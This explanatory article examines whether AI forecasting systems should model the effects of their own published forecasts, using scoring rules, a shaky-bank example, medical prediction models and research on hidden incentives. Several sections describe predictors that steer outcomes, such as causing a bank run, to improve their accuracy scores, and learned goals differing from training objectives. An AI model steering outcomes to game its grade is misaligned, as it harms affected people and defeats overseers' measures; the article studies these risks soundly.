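# Should an AI predictor ignore or model the effects of its own forecasts?

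## What it means for a predictor to ignore or to model its own influence

An AI predictor is an AI system that only outputs forecasts or answers to questions, usually as probabilities. If a user asks whether a new drug will pass its trial, the system returns a probability such as 0.35. It does not run the trial or buy shares in the company. Writers on AI safety also call such a system an oracle, and many of them have hoped that it would be safer than an AI agent, which takes its own actions to pursue a goal.

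People ask for forecasts so that they can act on them, and their actions can change the event being forecast. Whoever builds a predictor therefore has to decide whether it should forecast as though nobody will act on its forecasts, or predict how people will react and take the effects into account. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the predictor that the research organisation LawZero is building, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that a system that ignores its influence risks systematic error, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to make its estimates come true.

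### Grading a forecast

Much of the worry about incentives starts from how developers grade predictors. Suppose a predictor announces a probability p for a yes-or-no event, and write x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared error (p − x)², so lower is better. If the true probability of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

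The first term on the right is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else, so the honest probability gets the best expected grade. When q = 0.20, the expected grade is 0.16 for the honest forecast, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.50, and 0.20 for a forecast of zero, where lower is better. A proper scoring rule is any way of grading forecasts that gives the honest probability the best expected grade, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) covers several others, including the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

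AI developers already use such rules. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, grades them by the Brier score on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Trading profit would be a worse measure, because an agent can raise it by betting heavily on near-certain events without forecasting any better.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If q is fixed, a forecaster cannot reduce the second term in the formula above, q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an event with even odds and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 0.9. If the forecast can change q, a forecaster can improve its expected score by making the outcome more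 certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that in this setting the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out.

### Forecasts that move their targets

A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts by being published. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of forecasts that raise or lower that probability. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet sends drivers there and fills it up. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with enough authority would change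 the economy and so invalidate itself.

The reaction function r(p) gives the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public. If the forecast has no influence, r is constant. The baseline is the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast. It need not equal r(p) for any p, since publishing no forecast can affect the event differently than publishing a number.

A self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, remains correct after publication, so that r(p) = p. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever the reaction function is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A continuous reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge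 to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

If the reaction function has a jump, there may be no forecast that remains correct once published. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so every possible forecast is wrong.

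Self-consistent forecasts can also be uninformative. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find, with modest computation, forecasts that match the outcomes they help to cause, even when small changes in the forecast change those outcomes abruptly. But he also constructs cases where forecasts pass every such test and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

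### A shaky bank

Consider a bank in poor shape whose depositors have begun to worry. A predictor announces the chance p that the bank will fail within a month. All the numbers here are invented. (The sociologist Robert Merton told a similar story in the 1940s, about a sound bank ruined by a rumour.)

With no announcement, the chance of failure is 0.20. A forecast of 0.10 or lower calms the depositors, who leave their money where it is, and the chance drops to 0.02. Above 0.10, each extra percentage point in the announcement frightens enough people to add three points to the true chance, up to a ceiling of 0.99. In symbols:

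- r(p) = 0.02 for p up to 0.10
- r(p) = 0.02 + 3(p − 0.10) for higher p, with a cap at 0.99

| Announced chance p | True chance after the announcement, r(p) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

Exactly three forecasts are self-consistent. On the flat stretch at the bottom, the true chance is always 0.02, so only an announcement of 0.02 matches it. On the sloping stretch, the condition is p = 0.02 + 3(p − 0.10), which simplifies to 2p = 0.28 and gives p = 0.14. From an announcement of about 0.42 upward, the cap holds the true chance at 0.99, so the only match is 0.99. The middle forecast is sensitive to small errors, as the table shows. Announcing 0.15, one point above it, raises the true chance to 0.17, which makes the announcement two points too low.

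The baseline of 0.20 is not among the three answers. It is accurate if no forecast is published, but stops being accurate once depositors read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) holds that having several answers is the usual situation. Its example, a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, also has three. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that number come true, and so does announcing 0.8, but that answer is unstable.

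Both designs are risky. A predictor that ignores its influence may announce a forecast of 0.20 and help start the run that makes the bank fail. If the predictor instead models its influence, it may choose whichever forecast best serves its score or some other goal, and so push the bank towards failure while forecasting that failure with perfect accuracy.

That kind of steering could have two sources. The first is the grade itself. A system that pursues the Brier score its developers graded it on can improve that score by steering the outcome, if they forgot to prevent this. The second is inner misalignment, in which training produces a system with a goal that differs from the one its developers graded it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea. A learning algorithm searches through possible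 settings of a neural network and keeps those that score well. The resulting network may itself search for outputs according to an objective that nobody wrote down.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door is red during training, so reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects. Similarly, a predictor could be accurate throughout training but, after release, make forecasts that serve some other goal that happened to coincide with accuracy in the training data. They add that a trained system need not have a goal at all. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer shaped it to, even though it does no searching itself.

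### Where "consequence-blind" comes from

The term "underspecification" comes from Hudson and Treutlein (2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast would come true, and something else has to determine which one it gives. One could try to make the oracle give the forecast that is better for humanity, but that would require instilling good values in a powerful system, which is the problem people had turned to oracles to avoid.

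Hudson and Treutlein propose instead an oracle that chooses its forecast without considering the effects of announcing it. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one forecast is valid and the oracle gains nothing by steering the outcome. They call oracles of this kind consequence-blind and all others consequence-aware.

Later, the same essay defines a consequence-blind oracle more strictly, as one that ignores any relation between its model of the world and its own prediction. The two definitions do not quite match. A predictor that can describe in detail how depositors would react to each possible announcement, but does not use this when choosing its forecast, meets the looser definition and fails the stricter one. The term "consequence-aware" is also used loosely. Hudson and Treutlein describe a consequence-aware oracle that forecasts the real world as choosing its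 forecast and the resulting world together to achieve some objective, which goes well beyond being aware of consequences.

A consequence-blind predictor, on the looser definition, does not consider the effects of its own forecast when choosing it. An impact-aware predictor represents those effects, whether or not it also chooses forecasts for their sake. A single system can be both under these definitions.

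Whether a predictor is blind to its own influence is also separate from which question it is asked. A counterfactual forecast is a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast; for the bank, the correct one is 0.20. A predictor that gives only counterfactual forecasts can still take its real influence into account. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still pick an answer to impress their friends in the real one.

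It is hard to define exactly what a predictor must ignore to be blind to its own influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023, including Hudson and Treutlein) calls the concept "somewhat nebulous" and lists several channels of influence. The people who asked may react to the answer. Other AI systems may try to anticipate it, so even an unpublished forecast can affect the world. Copies or later versions of the predictor may reason in the same way, so its answer is evidence about theirs. An answer can also change which questions people ask next, and how many. A predictor might ignore how the depositors react to its forecast but still account for how the forecast affects the regulator's next question.

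### Four things that "aware" can mean

People debating whether a predictor should be aware of its influence often conflate four facts about the predictor. These facts can vary independently, and each has its own balance of risk and benefit.

The first issue is whether the predictor represents the effects of its own answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal account of LawZero's design, requires the predictor to answer questions of the form "how likely is this event if the system releases the answer q?" It treats the release as an intervention, a value set from outside, so the predictor considers what the answer would cause and draws no conclusions about the past from it. Asking the question for every q would trace out the whole reaction function for the bank. The predictor needs this knowledge to forecast that an announcement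 would set off a run, but the same knowledge shows how to influence people. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is harmless in a system that nothing has shaped to prefer one outcome over another, and they devote most of the paper to trying to secure that condition. Leaving the knowledge out may be impractical anyway. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a capable system might infer its own influence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

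Suppose a predictor's developers train it only on bank records from before it existed. Its forecasts did not affect those outcomes, so, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains, training on them neither rewards nor penalises it for accounting for its influence. This training therefore doesn't determine how it will behave after release. Now suppose the developers publish its forecasts, wait a month, and adjust it according to its Brier score. Its score can now improve because it predicts outcomes better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or because its forecasts make outcomes easier to predict, which they call steering. Steering can happen even if the predictor doesn't represent depositors, because the adjustment favours whatever habits scored well, regardless of why they did. The developers would also get real evidence about how depositors react, which is hard to obtain otherwise.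 Consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward or select a predictor for what its published forecasts bring about, gives up that kind of feedback for the sake of safety.

Another sense of "aware" is selection, where the predictor picks answers for their effects. Hudson and Treutlein illustrate it with two forecasts that would each prove correct if published, one giving an outcome an 80% chance and the other giving it 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because outcomes further from 50-50 are easier to score well on. A predictor that only reports its estimates has no preference between the two. Both predictors may represent their influence equally well, and both would have looked the same on historical data. Most of the danger comes from selection, and it is hard to see what it adds to accuracy, since either forecast would be correct once published.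 Still, a predictor that has to announce a single number needs some way to break the tie when several forecasts would come true. Heitzig thinks the system could learn to exploit any tiebreaking rule it applies itself, and he would remove its choice between forecasts while leaving their influence in place.

Finally, a harm check is a step outside the predictor that can use its forecast of an answer's effects to estimate the harm of releasing the answer and decide whether to hold it back. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the predictor only returns probabilities and cannot withhold them. Separate code uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer went out, compares that with the risk of staying silent, and publishes nothing if the difference is too large. The same code chooses among self-consistent forecasts by criteria that people have written down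 and can audit. Consequences therefore govern what gets published, but through a rule that people can read and change. However, the check depends on the predictor's own estimate of harm. If the predictor is blind in the stricter sense, and has no representation of how depositors respond to its announcements, the check will release the forecast that starts the run.

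## Judging when a published forecast will change the outcome and do harm

Most forecasts have no effect on what they forecast. A prediction that Halley's comet will return does not alter its orbit, as Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A forecast can change an outcome only if readers believe it enough to act on it, can act before the event, and can affect the result by acting. If any of these conditions fails, the outcome does not depend on the forecast, so a consequence-blind predictor and an impact-aware one should give the same number.

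Merton's essay named the self-fulfilling prophecy and illustrated it mainly with a bank run. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. On a Wednesday, two dozen factory workers queue at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. The queues grow as more depositors see them, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton adds that whoever started the rumour can now cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along, and he calls the result a "reign of error".

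All three conditions hold in this story. The depositors believed the rumour and could withdraw their money the same day, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

Merton made the bank up, though. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) reviews statistical studies of American banks from before federal deposit insurance and finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended and later reopened looked much like banks that had never closed. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived. Biggs attributes this to large depositors, who had better information and kept their money in the sound banks.

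A frightening forecast is probably most dangerous for a bank that is already weak. Large depositors can steady a sound bank, but they might not if they relied on the same AI forecast as everyone else.

### Whether readers will believe the forecast

Biggs's comparison of two kinds of placebo study gives some idea of how much the strength of a belief matters. In ordinary clinical trials, patients know they may be getting a dummy treatment, and the placebo reduces pain by about 0.27 standard deviations. In experiments where researchers tell patients they are getting an effective painkiller, the placebo reduces pain by 0.85 standard deviations. A forecast that readers half believe should likewise move events less than one they trust completely.

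AI forecasts have recently become much easier to trust. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. In September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

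The best human forecasters still have a small lead over bots on some measures. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of luck, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

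People are already acting on these forecasts. In the Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, founders of forecasting companies say hedge funds have been their quickest buyers. Some customers of one company, Mantic, use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American firm with scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government. Price helps explain the demand. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

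People may not act on a forecast even when the forecaster has a good record. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently committed much of its money and energy to such a treaty. He was briefly alarmed, but decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at and did not give up. If he and the movement's donors had believed the forecasts, they might have stopped funding the work, which would have made the treaty even less likely.

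The tournaments also don't show how well a system would do when its forecast strongly affects the outcome. Their questions concern things like oil prices and elections, which one entrant's forecast is unlikely to move, so a system can match the best humans without being tested on such cases.

### Whether readers can act in time

Millingville's depositors had to stand in line, but AI investors can withdraw almost instantly. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, examine what happens when many investors are AI systems. In their model, each investor chooses to run or to stay. Staying costs c, and it brings in b only if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds the financial system's resilience, a number between 0 and 1.

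Suppose a human who tries to get out succeeds with probability s, while an AI always succeeds. If AI systems make up a share m of investors, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

(c/b) × [(1 − m)s + m].

If c/b = 0.5 and s = 0.6 (invented numbers), the threshold is 0.30 with no AI investors, 0.40 when they are half the market, and 0.50 when they are all of it. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would be safe with no AI investors but would collapse if they were half the market, even though its underlying finances were the same. Fast investors do more damage to whoever stays behind, so everyone has more reason to leave first.

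Two other mechanisms in the model do not depend on speed. AI systems may estimate the state of the market more precisely than people do, in which case either almost nobody runs or almost everybody does. They may also draw on the same data and similar designs, and so receive much the same signal. When shared information is precise enough relative to private information, both a run and calm can be stable outcomes, and the shared signal helps investors coordinate on one of them.

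A published forecast from a trusted predictor would be a shared signal of this kind. If the model is right, making a predictor more accurate and more widely read also makes its forecasts have more effect on the outcomes they predict. That is a reason to doubt that better forecasting alone will solve the problem.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. Their argument is theoretical. They cite flash crashes involving algorithmic trading as a precedent, but no observed bank run caused by AI. A builder who plans to publish a forecast, watch the reaction and issue a correction should still ask whether the correction would come in time.

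### How an honest forecast can ruin a bank

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) proved that a continuous reaction function always has a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that stays correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon proved the same that year. These proofs answered the many social scientists who doubted that anyone could make a correct public prediction about society, because people's reactions would spoil it.

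The result has limits. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved. Publishing a correct forecast can also do great harm. A forecast of 0.99 that the shaky bank will fail is correct because publishing it causes the bank to fail.

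The 1954 argument also assumes a forecaster who uses the reaction function, which a consequence-blind predictor does not do. Suppose depositors always respond in the same way to the latest announcement. If a consequence-blind predictor correctly estimates the shaky bank's baseline at 0.20 and announces it, the announcement frightens depositors and raises the true chance of failure to 0.02 + 3(0.20 − 0.10) = 0.32. When the developers update the predictor the next day with the latest withdrawals, it takes the new situation as given and announces 0.32.

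| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.347 |
| 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.106 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

Each forecast was an honest estimate given conditions at the time. The predictor was not trying to make the bank fail or to improve its own score. After four announcements, the bank is almost certain to fail and the predictor's accuracy is nearly perfect. Announcing 0.02 on the first day would have kept the bank open 98% of the time, but the predictor's expected score would have been 0.020, slightly worse than its score when its forecasts cause the bank to fail.

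The refreshed forecasts move further from the self-consistent forecast of 0.14 each round because the reaction function is steep. Its slope is 3 between its flat stretches, so each round triples the distance, from 0.06 to 0.18 to 0.54. If the slope were between 0 and 1, the distance would shrink each round and the forecasts would converge.

Whether the forecasts raise or lower the risk depends on where the predictor starts. Suppose a slightly healthier bank has a baseline of 0.13 and the same depositors. The blind predictor announces 0.13, which lowers the true chance to 0.11. Further announcements of 0.11 and 0.05 bring it down to 0.02, where it stays. The predictor's blindness makes this bank safer, again without anybody intending it.

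A defender of blind predictors could argue that 0.20 was a good answer and the mistake was showing it to depositors, since a bank supervisor who read it in private could have arranged an emergency loan. That seems right, so a reaction function is specific to an audience as well as to a question. But whoever chooses the audience must first know how each one would react, and a forecast of 0.20 doesn't include that information.

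### Harm that accuracy statistics miss

Medical forecasts can do harm by changing who gets treated. Hospitals use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors use the predictions to decide whom to treat. Researchers usually fit these models to the records of past patients, so the models predict outcomes under the old treatment policy and don't account for how their own predictions will change it.

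In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to ease their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

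The usual check on such a model is its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who survive from those who die. The standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The check fails in this invented example. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the first group still has 60 survivors but the second has only 20. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the AUC rises to 0.71 because the difference between the two groups' survival rates has grown.

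A calibration check would catch the change in this case. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. The centre's model still gives 40% to patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that is calibrated on historical records and that doctors then use to decide who gets treated. They prove that it stays calibrated only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment policy is unchanged or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed anyone's outcomes. If it loses its calibration after deployment, outcomes have changed, for better or worse.

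If the centre refits its model to the new records, as would be natural, the model will predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. It will then be calibrated again, but under a policy that leads to more deaths. The same thing happened to the shaky bank's predictor when its developers updated it.

This evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no patient records. The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, harmful cases occur even with moderate treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rises by more than 0.1. Real practice can be similar. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, though the paper does not show that any such score has harmed patients.

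### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some published forecasts do good because people's reactions make them wrong. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" but discussed it only in a footnote, and Biggs notes that it has received little attention since. It matters here because it is the case that most favors a predictor that ignores the effects of its own forecasts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a town has a 0.50 chance of a measles outbreak if no forecast is published. After a public forecast of p, some parents vaccinate their children, which lowers the chance to r(p) = 0.50 − 0.40p. A blind predictor announces the baseline of 0.50, and the true chance falls to 0.30. An impact-aware predictor that looks for a self-consistent forecast announces about 0.36, and the true chance is then also about 0.36. The second forecast is correct, but it leaves the town with a higher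 chance of an outbreak than the first does.

A developer who compared Brier scores would still prefer the second predictor, because its expected score is 0.23 and the blind one's is 0.25. A predictor that chose its forecasts to protect the town would announce 1.00, which would lower the chance to 0.10. That might work for a while, but parents who noticed the exaggeration would presumably stop listening, and the forecasts would no longer affect the chance.

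Van Amsterdam and colleagues find the same pattern in hospitals. A model picks out people at high risk of a heart attack, doctors give them preventive drugs that nobody was getting before, and fewer of them have heart attacks. High-risk and low-risk patients now fare more alike, so the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. In their simple setting, anyone who knows the earlier policy can work out what a change in the AUC means:

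| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

They offer this as a way to check whether a model caused harm after hospitals adopted it without a proper trial. They do not recommend this check as a substitute for the trial.

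### Estimating the reaction function

A builder who suspects that a question is performative needs to know the size and direction of the effect, and how steep the reaction function is near the number the predictor is likely to announce. The cleanest way to measure these is to withhold some forecasts at random. The predictor forecasts every case, and a coin toss decides whether each forecast is published. Among the cases with a forecast near 0.20, the frequency of the event in the withheld group estimates the baseline, and the frequency in the published group estimates r(0.20).

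Biggs describes a medical experiment with the same logic. Patients on an intravenous drip all receive a painkiller, but only some know when it is going in. The difference in pain between the two groups is the effect of believing in the treatment, separate from the effect of the drug.

The method needs many cases. An experimenter would need about 200 banks in each group to distinguish a baseline of 0.20 from a true chance of 0.32, using the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% significance level. Getting that many cases is feasible for traffic forecasts or hospital patients but nearly impossible for failing banks, and few supervisors would agree to decide at random whether to issue a warning.

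Cases can also affect each other. If a published forecast starts a run on one bank, depositors at a nearby bank may panic too, even without a forecast about their own. The remedy is to randomise whole regions or institutions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this type of trial for medical models, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and researchers compare how all the caregivers' patients fare. Such a trial measures the outcome people care about, whether patients do better, without relying on the AUC.

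Another limit of random withholding is that it shows how people react only to numbers the predictor would have announced. To learn how depositors would respond to 0.30 when the honest forecast is 0.20, someone would have to publish a number they believed to be false. Researchers can instead use existing variation, such as when two forecasting companies give different numbers for similar banks. Biggs describes school studies of this kind, which test whether teachers' expectations predict later results after allowing for pupils' earlier performance. But alarming forecasts tend to follow bad news, so an analyst who fails to account for some of that news will attribute its effects to the forecast.

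Readers may also behave differently in an experiment than they do afterwards. Biggs argues that experiments usually understate the power of belief, because people who know they are in a study are suspicious. Withholding a forecast can also have an effect, since depositors who expect one every month may be scared when it is missing. A forecast's effects can fade, too. In one experiment that Biggs reports, researchers reversed the popularity ranking on a music website, and users began downloading the songs that had been least popular. Over time the very best songs climbed back up, since listeners could judge them for themselves. Depositors cannot inspect a bank's loans so easily, and once the bank has failed it is too late for them to correct their mistake.

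Financial crises are probably the hardest case. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that nobody knows in advance how governments and regulators will respond to the next one. Policymakers like to keep their intentions vague, senior officials come and go, and even the officials themselves do not know what they would do until they face a crisis. None of this is in historical data, so a model of their reactions estimated in calm years may be wrong in a crisis, when it matters most.

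A builder could also ask an impact-aware predictor for the reaction function, but present systems may not be good at this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a late-2026 Astral Codex Ten essay by Alexander, describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Causal questions are harder to study, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. To study them, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

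Until such tests give better results, a predictor's own prediction of how readers will react is a weak basis for publishing a forecast when the reaction function is steep. Real reactions are better evidence, but the builder can collect them only by publishing some forecasts. Grading the predictor on those records, however, could reward it for steering outcomes.

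## Choosing the training signal: the case for leaving real-world effects out

At the shaky bank, developers who graded a predictor on how its published forecasts turned out would reward it for causing a run.

If the predictor announces a 0.02 probability of a bank run, depositors stay calm and its expected Brier loss is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If it announces 0.99, they panic and the expected loss is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. No other announcement has a lower expected loss, including the remaining self-consistent forecast, 0.14, which has an expected loss of 0.1204. A predictor that knows how depositors react therefore minimizes its expected loss by announcing 0.99 and causing the run.

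The logarithmic score also favours the run, with an expected penalty of 0.056 for announcing 0.99, compared with 0.098 for announcing 0.02. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule gives better expected scores when the outcome probabilities are more extreme.

The predictor scores better when the outcome is more certain, whether the bank fails or survives. If calm depositors brought the chance of failure down to 0.005, the best announcement would be 0.005, with an expected loss of about 0.005, and the same predictor would save the bank. Whether it does good or harm depends on which outcome it can make more certain, rather than on anyone's choice.

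A predictor that picks announcements this way behaves like an agent, because it compares the consequences of its possible announcements and chooses the one that makes the world most predictable. If the bank's supervisor found a way to reassure depositors, so that announcing 0.99 no longer caused a panic, the predictor would switch to whichever announcement now made the outcome most certain. It would do this even though its developers gave it no goal except accuracy. Bengio and colleagues suggest inferring intention when a system reliably produces an outcome that would almost never result from behaviour not aimed at it.

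The case for leaving real-world effects out of the training signal is that a predictor has no incentive to make the world more predictable if the effects of its forecasts never count towards their grades. Developers then don't have to list every harmful way it could do so, or teach it which outcomes people would prefer.

### How selection finds a hidden incentive

Ordinary training can fail to respond to the incentive even when it exists. Gradient descent, the usual method, treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts the predictor's settings towards a forecast that would have scored better. If a bank fails after a forecast of 0.30, the adjustment raises the forecast. Repeated adjustments can contribute to a bank run, as the daily updates at the shaky bank did, but the calculation never compares a world where the bank fails with one where it survives.

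Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learner starts to exploit its influence on its own future data anyway. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could gain from some behaviour but acts as though it could not. They worried that a seemingly harmless change to the learning method might lead the learner to act on the incentive.

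In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. This trick adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. A learner fails the test if it uses the trick.

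Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies settings such as learning speed. Learners in large populations often failed. The short-sighted updates and the scoring were the same as before, but a learner that happened to predict above 0.5 faced easier rounds afterwards, scored well, and was copied into the next generation.

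A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the present reward should always defect, and plain learners did. Population-based training again led to cooperation. More surprisingly, Q-learning did too, though it estimates the average reward of each action without a population or selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates right after cooperating, so it sees good rewards when it cooperates and attributes them to the current move instead of the previous one.

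The remedy they tried, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes the next round easier is not the one that benefits. In the two small tests, it reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, although with ten learners and selection after every step, some still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in a larger simulation of a news site, where population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a developer who tested only less accurate ones would have missed it.

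These are toy systems, and the researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation. The results show that selection can find an incentive that gradient descent misses, but not how often this would happen in a commercial forecaster.

Hudson's more recent experiments, also in a toy environment, show that training can instil this behaviour and at least partly remove it. The models predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker, and Hudson deliberately included the forecasts' effect on the decision maker's choice in the training signal. The models became more accurate about the action the decision maker took but less accurate across all eight. The decision maker's welfare levelled off early. Hudson then took models that had already learned to steer and removed that part of the signal, to imitate training on historical data. They steered less, and the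 decision maker did better. Training two differing predictions against each other reduced the steering further and faster.

### Four ways in

Developers would rarely do what Hudson did and deliberately adjust a predictor through the effects of its forecasts. Hudson lists four ways that steering can arise without it:

- The predictor searches through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either because developers built it to search or because it learned to.
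- Something other than gradient descent selects among predictors, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- The predictor trains only on historical data but generalises in a way that leads it to steer once it can influence outcomes.
- Developers produce a powerful model by some process that does not use gradient updates.

Hudson's hospital example shows how much difference search can make. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. Under gradient descent, the forecast for these patients never settles, so at least some of them get the extra care. When the forecast is above 70%, they get extra care and most survive, so the updates push the forecast down. When it is 70% or below, they don't get extra care and most die, so the updates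 push it back up.

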